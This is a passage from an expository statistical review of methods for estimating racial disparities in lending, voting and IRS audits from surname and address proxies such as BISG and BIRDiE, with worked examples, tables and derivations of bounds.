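Kallus and colleagues cite two earlier mortgage studies, by Baines and Courchane and by Zhang, that suggested BISG exaggerates disparities. In *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, Zhang (2018) compared several proxies with the race that mortgage applicants had reported, and BISG predicted it best. Zhang proposed assigning each borrower to the most probable group, which keeps borrowers whom a cut-off would exclude. This gave more accurate estimates of gaps in mortgage pricing than the methods then in use. With two groups, however, the rule is the same as a 50% cut-off, so it can go wrong in the same ways.

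In small-business lending, the error went the other way. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied applications made through Lendio, an online loan marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. They used photographs from LinkedIn and other sites to classify about 11,000 applicants as Black or not Black, first with a facial-recognition model and then by checking the images by hand. They also gave each applicant a second label drawn at random from the BISG probabilities, so someone with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labeled Black. In a large sample, random labels give about the same result as the weighting estimator.

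| Approval rate | Labels from photographs | Labels from BISG |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Other applicants | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Gap | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

The gap was 43% smaller with BISG than with the other method. Lenders approved 5.6% of applications from people whom both methods labelled Black, but 8.7% from people whom only BISG labelled Black. Combining these two groups raised the apparent approval rate for Black applicants. The formula of Chen et al. predicts that the gap will be understated in this case, because Black applicants were approved less often than other people with the same BISG label.

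Labels from photographs also contain errors. In a separate set of government-backed loans for which borrowers had stated their race, the photographic label had a correlation of 0.87 with stated race, compared with 0.37 for the random BISG label. The photographs are therefore a much better benchmark, but only for applicants with a matching online profile. Neither gap is adjusted for credit risk, so neither measures discrimination.

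Greenwald and colleagues add that the estimator can influence lenders' decisions. If a regulator judges lenders by BISG, lenders can improve their measured results by approving more applicants who BISG predicts are Black, including many who aren't. In a model fitted to the Lendio figures, a lender under pressure to remove the BISG gap has a measured approval rate of 8.07% for both groups. The actual rates are 7.15% for Black applicants and 8.24% for other applicants. About a quarter of the gap that would exist without regulation remains, undetected by the regulator.

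In *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025) linked American tax data to records of race and ethnicity and tested BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names. BIFSG overstated the probability that non-White people were White, and estimates based on it also understated the differences between White and non-White taxpayers in the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The formulas of Chen and co-authors don't account for such errors in the probabilities. In North Carolina's voter file, a third case, the estimated gap in Democratic registration was less than half the true gap.

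Regulators and insurers often put predicted race into a regression to control for other differences between customers. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that the coefficient for each predicted group is then a weighted mixture of the true effects for the groups whose members were assigned to it. In the two-neighbourhood example, 80% of the people labelled b belong to b and 20% belong to a. If the true approval rates were 51.7% for b and 93.3% for a in both neighbourhoods, the rate for people labelled b would be 0.8 × 51.7 + 0.2 × 93.3, or 60%. The measured gap would shrink from 41.7 points to 25.

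Mixing alone would tend to make disparities based on predicted labels look too small, but labelling errors can also be correlated with the outcome. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters, who report their race, to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. The labelling errors varied with an area's racial makeup and economic conditions, and remained correlated with premiums after the researchers added controls. Depending on that correlation, predicted race made disparities look smaller or larger than self-reported race did.

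This evidence doesn't support a general correction, such as treating every BISG estimate as too low. The understatements come mostly from weighting or random labels, and the overstatements from assigning people to groups by where they live. The errors also depend on how a particular lender or agency treats people with the same surname and address.

### Adding the decision to the prediction

Using the decision itself as a clue to a person's race can reduce these errors. If a lender refuses Black applicants more often, a refused applicant is more likely to be Black than an approved one with the same address. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues add this information to BISG in two ways. The first uses Bayes' rule to update each area's racial makeup separately for each outcome. The second trains a machine-learning model to predict race from the BISG probabilities, the outcome and other facts about the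 person.

The machine-learning method was tested on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states, and the Bayesian method on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, with party membership as the outcome. Both methods' estimates were much closer to the true rates than BISG's, especially for minority groups.

The estimator provably gives the right disparity if the average predicted probability of each group is correct among approved people and among refused people. In the two-neighbourhood example, this requires knowing how many of the 145 approved applicants belong to b, which neither of the auditor's two datasets contains. If the answer is 60, the approval rates are 60% for b and 85% for a, and the disparity is 25 points.

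The method gets the missing number from a third source, records that contain both race and the decision. In the mortgage test, 70% of the applications were used for this. Kwegyir-Aggrey and co-authors argue that a small amount of such data can help, and suggest that lenders could collect it from customers after making their decisions. Where that is possible, it may well be the best option. But the method relies on giving the auditor additional data, so its success doesn't show that surnames and addresses were enough.

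### What "spurious" can mean

Kallus and co-authors call any single estimate of an unidentified disparity "fundamentally spurious", which could mean that it is wrong, that the data alone don't support it, or that it reflects the analyst's arbitrary choices. Elsewhere in the paper they write more carefully that earlier estimators are generally biased unless very strong assumptions hold, and that estimates based on imputed race are very sensitive to arbitrary settings such as the cut-off.

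Because the disparity is not identified, the data alone don't support a point estimate. Lenders with disparities of −15 and +55 would both produce the two datasets in the example. Any formula would therefore give the same answer for both lenders, and that answer must be at least 35 points off for one of them.

A margin of error doesn't solve the problem. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, point out that standard software understates the uncertainty of these estimates because it ignores the noise in predicting race. Their method includes this noise, but they say it does not correct any bias.

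It doesn't follow that the estimate is wrong. Each of the three estimates in the example is exactly right for some lender. Chen and co-authors demonstrated this with mortgage data in which they simulated the approvals, making them depend only on the applicant's income bracket. Using income as the proxy, the weighting estimator recovered the true disparities. The same would happen with a real algorithm if the proxies included all of its inputs, because two people with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race. (The auxiliary dataset would have to contain those inputs too.)

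An assumption can also be close enough to the truth to be useful. The weighting estimate in the two-neighbourhood example is off by 0.64 times the average gap between neighbours. If that gap is 5 points, the error is about 3 points, which is small compared with a range 70 points wide. Fisher and co-authors report similar success with the linear estimator in a partly simulated test based on 2023 mortgage records from Los Angeles. They predicted race from surnames alone, since surnames are less likely than addresses to affect a loan decision directly, and adjusted the starting racial shares for income. The typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for the weighting estimator with ordinary BISG. The two methods also differed in their proxy and starting shares, so the improvement can't be attributed to the linear estimator alone.

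The data can sometimes show that an estimate is wrong, as they did with the lender who approved everyone in the rich neighbourhood. They can also refute the linear assumption in less obvious cases. In the earlier version of the example with surnames, neighbourhood 1 had a set of 60 people who all belonged to b and a set of 40 split evenly between the groups, with 30 approvals in each set. If approval rates depended only on group, b's rate would be 50% from the first set, and a's rate would then be 100% from the second. Neighbourhood 2 would have had 90 approvals, but it had 85. The weighting assumption always passes this kind of test, because equal treatment of people with the same proxies is always compatible with the two datasets, so passing isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

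Whether an estimate depends on arbitrary choices varies from case to case. The cut-off is the clearest example of one that does. Without knowing people's race, nobody can tell which cut-off gives the smallest error, and different cut-offs can give very different answers. The weighting estimator has no cut-off, but its result still depends on which proxies the analyst includes. Adding the surnames changes all three estimates:

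| | Neighbourhood only | Neighbourhood and surname |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (cut-off of 50%) | 25 | 35 |
| Weighting | 15 | 21 |
| Linear | 42 | 44 |
| Full range | −15 to +55 | +5 to +55 |

Using the surnames isn't arbitrary, since they also narrow the range. But assuming equal treatment within neighbourhoods gives a different disparity here from assuming it within each combination of neighbourhood and surname, so at most one of these assumptions can be true. An analyst who knows how the lender makes decisions may have good grounds for choosing between them. Without that knowledge, an analyst who tries several estimators can report anything from 15 to 44 points for the same lender, and readers may never learn about the other estimates.

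Agreement among several estimators does little to guard against a misleading estimate. For the earlier lender who approved 70 people in each neighbourhood, all three estimators would give a disparity of exactly zero, although the true disparity could be as much as 40 points in either direction.

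## Using surnames to justify a single number

Surnames differ between racial groups, but among people of the same race, surname often has little connection with how a lender treats them or how they vote. The best argument for a point estimate relies on this observation. McCartan and colleagues built it into BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which uses ordinary BISG probabilities but replaces the assumption behind the weighting estimator.

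### Two assumptions

Let S be a person's surname and G the place where they live. When the proxies are surname and place, the weighting estimator assumes

$$\hat Y \perp A \mid S, G$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". Among people who share a surname and a place, race doesn't help to predict the decision. BIRDiE exchanges race and surname:

$$\hat Y \perp S \mid A, G$$

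Among people of the same race in the same place, surname doesn't help to predict the decision.

Both assumptions can also be stated for outcomes that no decision-maker sets, such as a voter's party registration. The weighting assumption implies that White and Black voters named Smith in the same county are equally likely to be Democrats, which is hard to believe anywhere in the American South. BIRDiE instead assumes that White voters in that county are equally likely to be Democrats whether they are named Smith or Thomas, which may not be exactly true but is probably close.

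BIRDiE's assumption allows race to affect the outcome through income, wealth, discrimination or anything else, as long as surnames have no separate connection with the outcome. Economists call this kind of condition an exclusion restriction and would call surname an instrumental variable for race, as income was for price in the supply-and-demand model.

The linear estimator assumes that each group has the same approval rate everywhere. BIRDiE's assumption is weaker because it lets a group's rate differ from place to place and requires it to be constant only across surnames within a place.

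### One equation per surname

The people in one place who share a surname are a mixture of groups, so their approval rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates. If surnames make no difference within a group, then

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid s,g)=\sum_r \mu_r(g)\,P(A=r\mid s,g)$$

where μ_r(g) is the approval rate of group r in place g. The lender's file supplies the left-hand side, and BISG supplies the probabilities on the right. Only the group rates are unknown, and they are the same for every surname. Each surname therefore gives one linear equation. There are thousands of surnames and only a handful of groups, so the sheer variety of surnames makes the problem easier.

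To see this in the two-neighbourhood example, suppose that all 200 applicants live in one town and that the two sets of 100 differ in surname rather than neighbourhood. Of the people with the first surname, 20% belong to a and the lender approved 60%. Of those with the second, 80% belong to a and the lender approved 85%. The equations are

$$0.2\,\mu_a+0.8\,\mu_b=0.60 \qquad\qquad 0.8\,\mu_a+0.2\,\mu_b=0.85$$

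Adding the two equations gives 1.45 for the sum of the rates, and subtracting the first from the second gives a difference of 0.25/0.6, or about 0.417. Group a's approval rate is therefore 93.3% and group b's is 51.7%. The surname assumption reduces the range of −15 to +55 points to a single disparity of 41.7 points. The linear estimator gave the same number because the two methods coincide when there is only one place.

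McCartan and colleagues prove that this works whenever the equations are consistent and the table of probabilities, with a row for each surname and a column for each group, has a rank equal to the number of groups. Rank is the number of rows that contain independent information. If both surnames had been 80% b, the second equation would have repeated the first or contradicted it, and we couldn't have found the two rates. Having many surnames isn't always enough. If every surname were exactly as common in group c as in group a, we could find only an average of the rates of a and c, even with a million surnames.

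Real surnames rarely fail the condition outright, but they can come close. In the example, the surnames' shares of group a differ by 60 points, so an error of 1 point in the difference between their approval rates changes the disparity by 1.7 points. If the shares were 45% and 55%, the same error would change it by 10 points. Black Americans' surnames are particularly difficult because many are also common among White people, as *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) shows with Florida's voter file. Fisher and colleagues recommend checking the condition number of the probability table, which measures how strongly small changes in the decisions can affect the estimated rates. On mortgage data from Los Angeles, it was about 10 when they predicted race from surname and address, and about 30 when they used surname alone.

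### What surplus equations can refute

With two groups, two suitable surnames are enough to solve for the rates, and every further surname provides a test. Suppose another 100 people in the town have a third surname, half of them from each group. Their approval rate should be halfway between 93.3% and 51.7%, which is 72.5%. If the lender approved 80% of them, no pair of group rates would fit all three equations. Unless chance explains the difference, either surnames matter within groups or the BISG probabilities are wrong.

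If the lender approved exactly 72.5%, the assumption passes the test but could still be false. A lender that decided by surname alone could produce the same three approval rates, and it would approve members of a and b equally often at each surname. Overall, it would approve 77.5% of a and 67.5% of b, a disparity of 10 points, but BIRDiE's assumption would still give 41.7. More surnames would not expose the mistake if approval rates kept falling in proportion to the share of b.

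McCartan and colleagues describe their assumptions as "not testable in observed data". They are right that no number of surnames can confirm the surname assumption, but the data can refute it in combination with the BISG probabilities, and their own check on North Carolina's voters (described below) found evidence against it.

An analyst also can't use the data to choose between the two assumptions. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within a place, the weighting estimate and the least-squares solution of the surname equations differ unless BISG separates the groups perfectly or weighting finds no disparity between the groups that BISG can't separate. The analyst therefore has to decide whether race or surname is more likely to be irrelevant once the other is known.

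### From equations to estimates

An analyst could solve the equations in each place by least squares and then average each group's rates across places, weighted by how many of its members live in each. But when a place has few records, least squares can give impossible results, such as an approval rate above 100%. BIRDiE uses a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. One version estimates each place separately, and another also uses data from the other places to estimate rates where there are few records.

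The usual algorithm first applies Bayes' rule to update each person's race probabilities using the decision, then re-estimates the group rates in each place from the updated probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the two-surname example, an approved applicant with the first surname ends up with a 31% probability of belonging to a, instead of 20%. The weighting estimator, applied to these updated probabilities, gives exactly BIRDiE's answer. Kwegyir-Aggrey and co-authors also used decisions to update race probabilities, but they needed records that contained race, whereas BIRDiE relies on its assumption to supply that information.

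The same method can estimate a true positive rate disparity if the analyst treats each combination of decision and true outcome as a separate result. The analyst must then assume that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to who would repay as well as to who gets a loan.

### North Carolina voters

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's October 2022 voter file, which records race. Black voters were much more likely than White voters to be registered as Democrats. In their preprint, the researchers predicted race from surname and census block, the smallest census area, but in the published version they report results using counties instead of blocks.

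| Estimated gap in Democratic registration | Surname and block | Surname and county |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| Most probable race | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| BIRDiE, each place separately | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| BIRDiE, with borrowing between places | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| True gap | 54.6 | 54.6 |

BIRDiE removed 78% to 85% of the weighting estimator's error, depending on the version and the size of the areas. It also gave nearly the same answer with counties as with blocks, although BISG's most probable race was correct for 80% of voters with blocks and 76% with counties. McCartan and colleagues conclude that analysts should worry less about predicting each person's race accurately and more about whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

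Assigning people to their most probable race gave low estimates, which fits a result by Chasalow and colleagues. They prove that, with two groups and under BIRDiE's assumption, this procedure always shrinks the disparity within a place towards zero, even if the race probabilities are perfect.

The improvement was mostly for White and Black voters. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, McCartan and colleagues found that all the methods had similarly small errors. When they estimated party registration separately for people who had and had not voted in 2020, BIRDiE's overall error was about a quarter of the weighting estimator's.

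BIRDiE's own error of about 6 points is not due to chance. The preprint used a million voters, and in the published version most of the 95% confidence intervals are too narrow to see on the graph. An analyst without access to voters' race would have reported a gap of about 49 points with a tiny margin of error, and the true gap would have been far outside that margin. McCartan and colleagues acknowledge that in large samples even small violations of the assumptions matter more than sampling error.

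An error of 6 points is still small compared with the ranges that Elzayn, Black and colleagues found in southern voter files, which ran from about −50 to +50 points for a different outcome. It is less clear how far this success extends to other outcomes, because party registration is a favourable case in which nobody grants or refuses it on the basis of a surname. McCartan and colleagues cite a separate comparison by Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez in which BIRDiE again did better than other methods.

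### The mortgage interest deduction

McCartan and colleagues then applied BIRDiE to a question whose answer nobody could check in this way. American homeowners who itemise their deductions can subtract mortgage interest from taxable income, and critics argue that this mainly benefits White taxpayers. The researchers analysed 17.1 million tax returns for 2019, a tenth of the total, and predicted race from the main filer's surname and ZIP code.

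| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share claiming the deduction | 10.6% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12% |
| Average deduction among claimants | $13,500 | $9,700 | $13,000 | $17,300 |

Lower home ownership was enough to explain why fewer Black filers claimed the deduction. It did not fully explain the Hispanic rate, which was 2.5 percentage points lower than McCartan and colleagues would expect from the share of Hispanic filers with mortgages. These estimates depend on the surname assumption. It is probably least reliable for Asian and Hispanic filers, whose surnames often indicate national origin, which may be related to income and home ownership.

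### A simpler version for lenders

Fisher and colleagues adapted the idea to loan approvals using two standard techniques. The first is the linear estimator, extended to several groups and solved by least squares. The second is maximum likelihood, which finds the group approval rates that make the recorded approvals and refusals most probable. Fisher and colleagues prove that both estimates approach the true rates as the data grow, if the race probabilities are correct, the proxies are unrelated to approval within each group, and the rank condition holds.

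Unlike BIRDiE, these versions do not estimate separate rates for each place, so their estimates can be wrong when approval depends on where people live. In one simulation, Fisher and colleagues raised or lowered approval rates in one of five places regardless of race. Once the change reached about 30 points, least squares did worse than the weighting and threshold estimators. An analyst can avoid this by predicting race from surnames alone, but this makes the estimates noisier.

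In the main test, on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles, the approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for White applicants. Estimates of this ratio were typically off by 10.6 percentage points with the weighting estimator, and by 2.2 with least squares and income-adjusted racial shares. The lowest errors came from using addresses as well as surnames.

Public mortgage records contain no names, so Fisher and colleagues created semi-synthetic data by giving each applicant a surname drawn at random from the census distribution for that applicant's race. They repeated this 10,000 times. Surnames drawn this way automatically satisfy the surname assumption, so the test shows how well the method works when that assumption is true, but provides no evidence that it is true of real borrowers.

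Some of the accuracy may also have been luck. Least squares did better with the income-adjusted racial shares than with the applicants' actual shares, although the adjusted figures put Asian and Pacific Islander applicants at 16% when they were really 31%. Two errors may have partly cancelled. The authors work at Stratyfy, a lending-software firm with a commercial interest in methods that lenders can use. That is no reason to doubt the proofs, but a test by outsiders on real surnames would be more persuasive.

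### Where the surname assumption fails

Name-based discrimination is the most direct violation of BIRDiE's assumption. If a manager reads job applications and rejects people because their names sound Black, surname affects the decision even among applicants of the same race. The weighting estimator can be better here if the analyst has all the information the manager used and includes it in the race predictions. If the manager never sees the names, McCartan and colleagues consider BIRDiE's assumption likely to hold. An algorithm that doesn't receive names can't discriminate by name directly, but its other inputs may still be related to surnames.

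National origin is a subtler problem, because coarse racial categories such as "Asian" combine people of different origins, who have different surnames and may also have different incomes. Suppose that, in the two-surname example, the lender approved 85% of group a at both surnames. In group b, it approved 43 of the 80 people with the first surname and 17 of the 20 with the second, because the second is typical of a richer immigrant community. The approval rate for b is 60%, so the true disparity is 25 points. The totals for each surname are the same as before, so BIRDiE would still estimate a disparity of 41.7 points.

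Adding first names improves race predictions but can make a single number harder to justify. Parents choose first names, and McCartan and colleagues warn that they may be more closely related to social class than surnames are.

Like the weighting estimator, BIRDiE needs accurate BISG probabilities. If 30% of the people with the first surname belonged to group a, rather than the assumed 20%, solving the two equations with the correct share would give a disparity of 50 points instead of 41.7. McCartan and colleagues provide a formula that bounds how far small errors of this kind can move the estimate, but the analyst has to guess the total size of the errors.

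McCartan and colleagues propose dealing with national origin by sorting surnames into broad ethnic groups and adding those groups to the model. This weakens the assumption, because surname must then be uninformative only among people of the same race who live in the same place and have names from the same ethnic group. They argue that if the estimates barely change, the original assumption was probably good enough.

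They tried this in North Carolina with nine groups of surnames, based mainly on birthplaces and ancestry in the 1930 census. The original assumption was false, though only slightly. After accounting for race and county, voters with long-established American surnames such as Smith and Brown were more likely to be Republicans, and voters with names from later European immigration were less likely. Most of the correlations were about 0.01. Adding the surname groups changed the estimated registration rates by 1 point on average and by 3.6 points at most.

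This is reassuring about national origin, but not about the estimate as a whole. The estimated gap between Black and White voters was still about 6 points too small, so a researcher who relied on the check would have been too confident. The surname groups were also crude. The South Asian group included Patel, but its two most common names were Wilson and Thomas. McCartan and colleagues correctly say that the groups only need to be correlated with people's origins, but a rough grouping can miss part of the problem. Errors in the BISG probabilities may account for the rest.

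Chasalow and colleagues' method could help because it can distinguish finer groups, such as Chinese and Japanese Americans. An analyst could then estimate a rate for each group instead of assuming that all Asian Americans in a place have the same rate.

McCartan and colleagues also recommend a small survey of people whose race the researcher can record. A random sample of 400 people from each group would measure a disparity to within about 7 points, enough to distinguish a disparity of 42 points from one of 25. A lender might be able to collect such answers under Regulation B's exception for self-tests, but some people would not respond, as happens in polls.

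## Assumptions that narrow the range without closing it

An analyst who doesn't know how far an estimate is from the truth may still know whether it is too high or too low. If the weighting estimate is too low and the linear estimate is too high, the true disparity lies between them. Elzayn and colleagues used this idea to study whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The resulting range is much narrower than the one the data give without assumptions.

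### Two errors in opposite directions

Let M equal 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b, and let p be a person's predicted probability of belonging to a. Assume that these probabilities are correct. With unlimited data, the true disparity and the two estimates are

$$\delta_{DD}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M,\hat Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\qquad\quad \hat\delta_W=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\hat Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\qquad\quad \hat\delta_L=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\hat Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

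The derivation uses the law of total covariance. If we sort people into categories, the covariance of two variables equals their average covariance within the categories plus the covariance of the category averages.

Sort people first by p. Among people with the same p, the average of M is p itself, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(M,\hat Y)=E[\mathrm{Cov}(M,\hat Y\mid p)]+\mathrm{Cov}(p,\hat Y)$$

Dividing by Var(M) and rearranging gives the earlier formula for the weighting estimate's error, with p in place of the proxies:

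$$\hat\delta_W=\delta_{DD}-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(M,\hat Y\mid p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

Now sort people by group instead. The groups' approval rates differ by δ_DD, and their average values of p differ by Var(p)/Var(M). The covariance of the group averages is the product of these two differences and Var(M), which comes to δ_DD × Var(p). Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,\hat Y)=E[\mathrm{Cov}(p,\hat Y\mid M)]+\delta_{DD}\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

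and dividing by Var(p) gives

$$\hat\delta_L=\delta_{DD}+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(p,\hat Y\mid M)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

If neither average covariance is negative, the weighting estimate is a lower bound on the disparity and the linear estimate is an upper bound. If neither is positive, the bounds are reversed. If one is positive and the other negative, the true disparity does not lie between the two estimates.

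The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same predicted probability of belonging to group a, members of a tend to be approved more often than members of b. The second is positive if, among members of the same group, approval tends to rise with that probability. Only the averages matter, so the pattern can reverse in a few neighbourhoods.

In the two-neighbourhood example, these conditions narrow the range from between −15 and +55 points to between 15 and about 42. Suppose the lender approves 75% of group a and 56% of group b in neighbourhood 1, and 87.5% of a and 75% of b in neighbourhood 2. Both conditions hold, because members of a are approved more often than their neighbours in b, and both groups are approved more often in neighbourhood 2, where more people belong to a. The disparity is 25 points, which is inside the narrower range. At −15, the lower end of the original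 range, members of b are approved more often than their neighbours in a, which violates the first condition. At +55, the lender approves half of group b in neighbourhood 1 but a quarter in neighbourhood 2, which violates the second.

The two formulas also show that assuming the signs is equivalent to assuming the range. The first covariance is non-negative exactly when the disparity is at least 15 points, and the second exactly when it is at most 41.7. The proposition is still useful because it replaces a claim about an unknown disparity with two claims about people's circumstances, which an analyst may be able to defend or check. It also requires weaker assumptions than either estimator. If the weighting assumption or the linear assumption is exactly true, the disparity is at one end of the range.

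### Audits of Black taxpayers

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000, or 0.53%. They used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each return's main filer was Black from the filer's first name, surname and census block group (an area of 600 to 3,000 people). Only 73% of returns had usable data on all three.

Here the outcome is an audit, and Black taxpayers are group a. The researchers had reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. For the first, Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC) may face more audits because of its rules about who can claim a child. Names and addresses don't fully reveal who is married, so Black taxpayers would probably face more audits than other people with the same predicted probability of being Black. For the second,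 some research has found that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names are worse off, and over part of the income scale, people with lower incomes face more audits.

| | Weighting estimate | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black taxpayers | 1.24% | 1.71% |
| Audit rate, other taxpayers | 0.43% | 0.36% |
| Gap | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| Ratio | 2.9 | 4.7 |

If the assumed signs are right, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. Sampling error is negligible with so many returns. Allowing for noise in the name and address data as well, the 95% confidence intervals for the gap in audit rates are 0.73 to 0.91 percentage points for the lower bound and 1.17 to 1.46 for the upper. The researchers found similar gaps for other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

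Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. But this explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates, because the gap among claimants is even larger, at 1.95 to 2.89 percentage points. In the researchers' preferred breakdown, differences among claimants account for 70% to 73% of the overall gap. Other breakdowns put the share between 32% and 83%, so the exact figure depends heavily on the breakdown used.

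### Checking the signs in North Carolina

Calculating either covariance requires knowing people's race, so Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers, 47% of the state's total, to the state's voter records, which include self-reported race. The published tests of the covariances' signs use about 1.6 million of these people.

| Average covariance, multiplied by 10,000 | All taxpayers | EITC claimants | Everyone else |
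|---|---|---|---|
| Between audits and race, at the same predicted probability | 5.8 | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| Between audits and predicted probability, within the same race | 2.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

All the positive figures are more than ten standard errors above zero. The zero means the upper bound lacks support for people who don't claim the EITC. The national estimates for this group are 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the true gap in the North Carolina records was 0.20 points, or 0.27 after reweighting to resemble the country. The upper bound may also fail for married couples who claim the EITC jointly and for people with high incomes.

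The check applies to the whole country only if both covariances have the same signs among taxpayers the economists couldn't match. These include people who weren't registered to vote, many who moved between filing their 2014 returns and the end of 2020, the date of the voter file, and almost everyone outside North Carolina. Reweighting made the matched taxpayers resemble the country in predicted race, sex, type of return, family situation and audit rate, and both covariances stayed positive. But reweighting can't correct for differences that tax records don't show.

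Voter files from six other states gave similar results, but all six are in the South and the match rates were only 23% to 39%. Elzayn and colleagues also cite work by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, who confirmed an audit gap in a national sample of residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

The sizes of the covariances don't have to carry over. For the national gap to be zero, the first covariance would have to be about −8.7 on the table's scale, very far from North Carolina's +5.8. Carrying over the sizes as well would give a single number, but not a reliable one. With the reweighted covariances, correcting the weighting estimate gives a national gap of 1.28 points, while correcting the linear estimate gives 0.99.

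The gap in the matched records was 0.84 points before reweighting and 1.28 after, so an estimate taken directly from those records depends heavily on the weights. A random national survey would avoid this problem, but audits are so rare that it would have to be very large. At the rates in the weighting estimate, a survey of 400 Black taxpayers and 400 others would include about five audits in the first group and two in the second.

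The proposition also requires correct race probabilities for taxpayers, not just for the general population. BIFSG's probabilities were roughly right in North Carolina, although they seemed somewhat too low for EITC claimants. Correcting them with the matched records widened the national range to 0.77 to 1.62 points, and predicting race from addresses alone gave a range of 0.70 to 1.74 points. The evidence that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the ratios of 2.9 and 4.7.

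### The range without the sign assumption

Elzayn and colleagues report that the assumption-free bounds of Kallus and colleagues don't determine even the direction of the audit gap. The published figures give audit rates for taxpayers grouped into 20 bands by predicted probability. These figures alone are consistent with any gap from about −0.5 to +4.3 points. Using the exact probabilities would narrow this range somewhat, but not enough to exclude zero.

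At the upper end of the range, every audited taxpayer is Black. For that to be true, the IRS would have had to audit 68% of Black taxpayers in the lowest band, where fewer than 1% of taxpayers are Black, but only 2% of Black taxpayers in the highest band, where 98% are Black. This pattern is consistent with the two datasets but absurd, and the second sign condition rules it out.

A serious objection to relying on assumption-free bounds alone is that an agency would learn almost nothing from them about whether it audited Black taxpayers more often. Officials might also treat a range that includes zero as evidence that there is no problem, and in this case they would have missed a gap larger than the overall audit rate.

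However, the narrower range comes from the sign assumption and the labelled subset (the matched records that show both race and audits for the same people), not from better use of the same data. The assumption-free range correctly describes what the IRS's files and the census can establish without them. An agency with no labelled subset would have only the arguments about marriage and names to justify the signs. Those arguments are reasonable, but the agency could not have learned from them that the second covariance was zero for most taxpayers.

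### Why the gap arises

The IRS selects most EITC audits automatically, without data on race, so the gap among claimants is unlikely to come from treating identical returns differently. To look for other causes, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014, which revealed underreporting even on returns the IRS would not normally have examined. They then simulated several ways of selecting EITC claimants for audit, keeping the overall audit rate the same.

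| Returns selected for audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

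A refundable credit is one the government pays out even if it exceeds the tax owed. Large overclaims of these credits usually involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, an error more common among Black claimants. The largest underreporting of any kind usually involves hidden business income, and the people who hide the most are disproportionately non-Black. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits, and this focus probably explains much of the gap.

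If the IRS changed the target, it would find more unpaid tax, but each audit would take more work. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other claimants.

Selecting by predicted overclaims produces a larger gap than selecting by true overclaims, so prediction errors seem to add to the gap. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's name is missing for 54% of the children whom Black claimants list and 37% of those whom other claimants list.

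These simulated rates are weighting estimates. The linear estimator gives disparities in the same directions, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the two estimates always have the same sign. The North Carolina check used actual audits, and a different selection rule could produce covariances with different signs.

### Gaps in error rates

In their 2024 paper on fairness metrics, Elzayn and colleagues extend the sign conditions to true positive rates and other error rates. The proof is the same but includes only the people the measure covers, such as creditworthy applicants when the measure is the true positive rate. Within that group, both covariances must have the right sign and the predicted probabilities must be correct.

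In the version of the two-neighbourhood example with true outcomes, the lender approved 50 of the 70 applicants who would repay in neighbourhood 1 and 75 of the 80 in neighbourhood 2. Suppose group a makes up the same share of applicants who would repay as of all applicants, 20% in neighbourhood 1 and 80% in neighbourhood 2. The weighting estimate of the true positive rate disparity is then 13 points and the linear estimate is 37, compared with an assumption-free range of −31 to +45.

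But the auditor can't take those shares from the census. If all 20 members of group a in neighbourhood 1 would repay, they make up 29% of the creditworthy applicants there, and the linear estimate rises to 43 points. A labelled subset can also help by showing the group shares among people who repaid.

Tests on voter records and data about criminal defendants produced ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods. But the narrower ranges also use a labelled subset, so, as with the tax audits, the comparison is between methods with different information.

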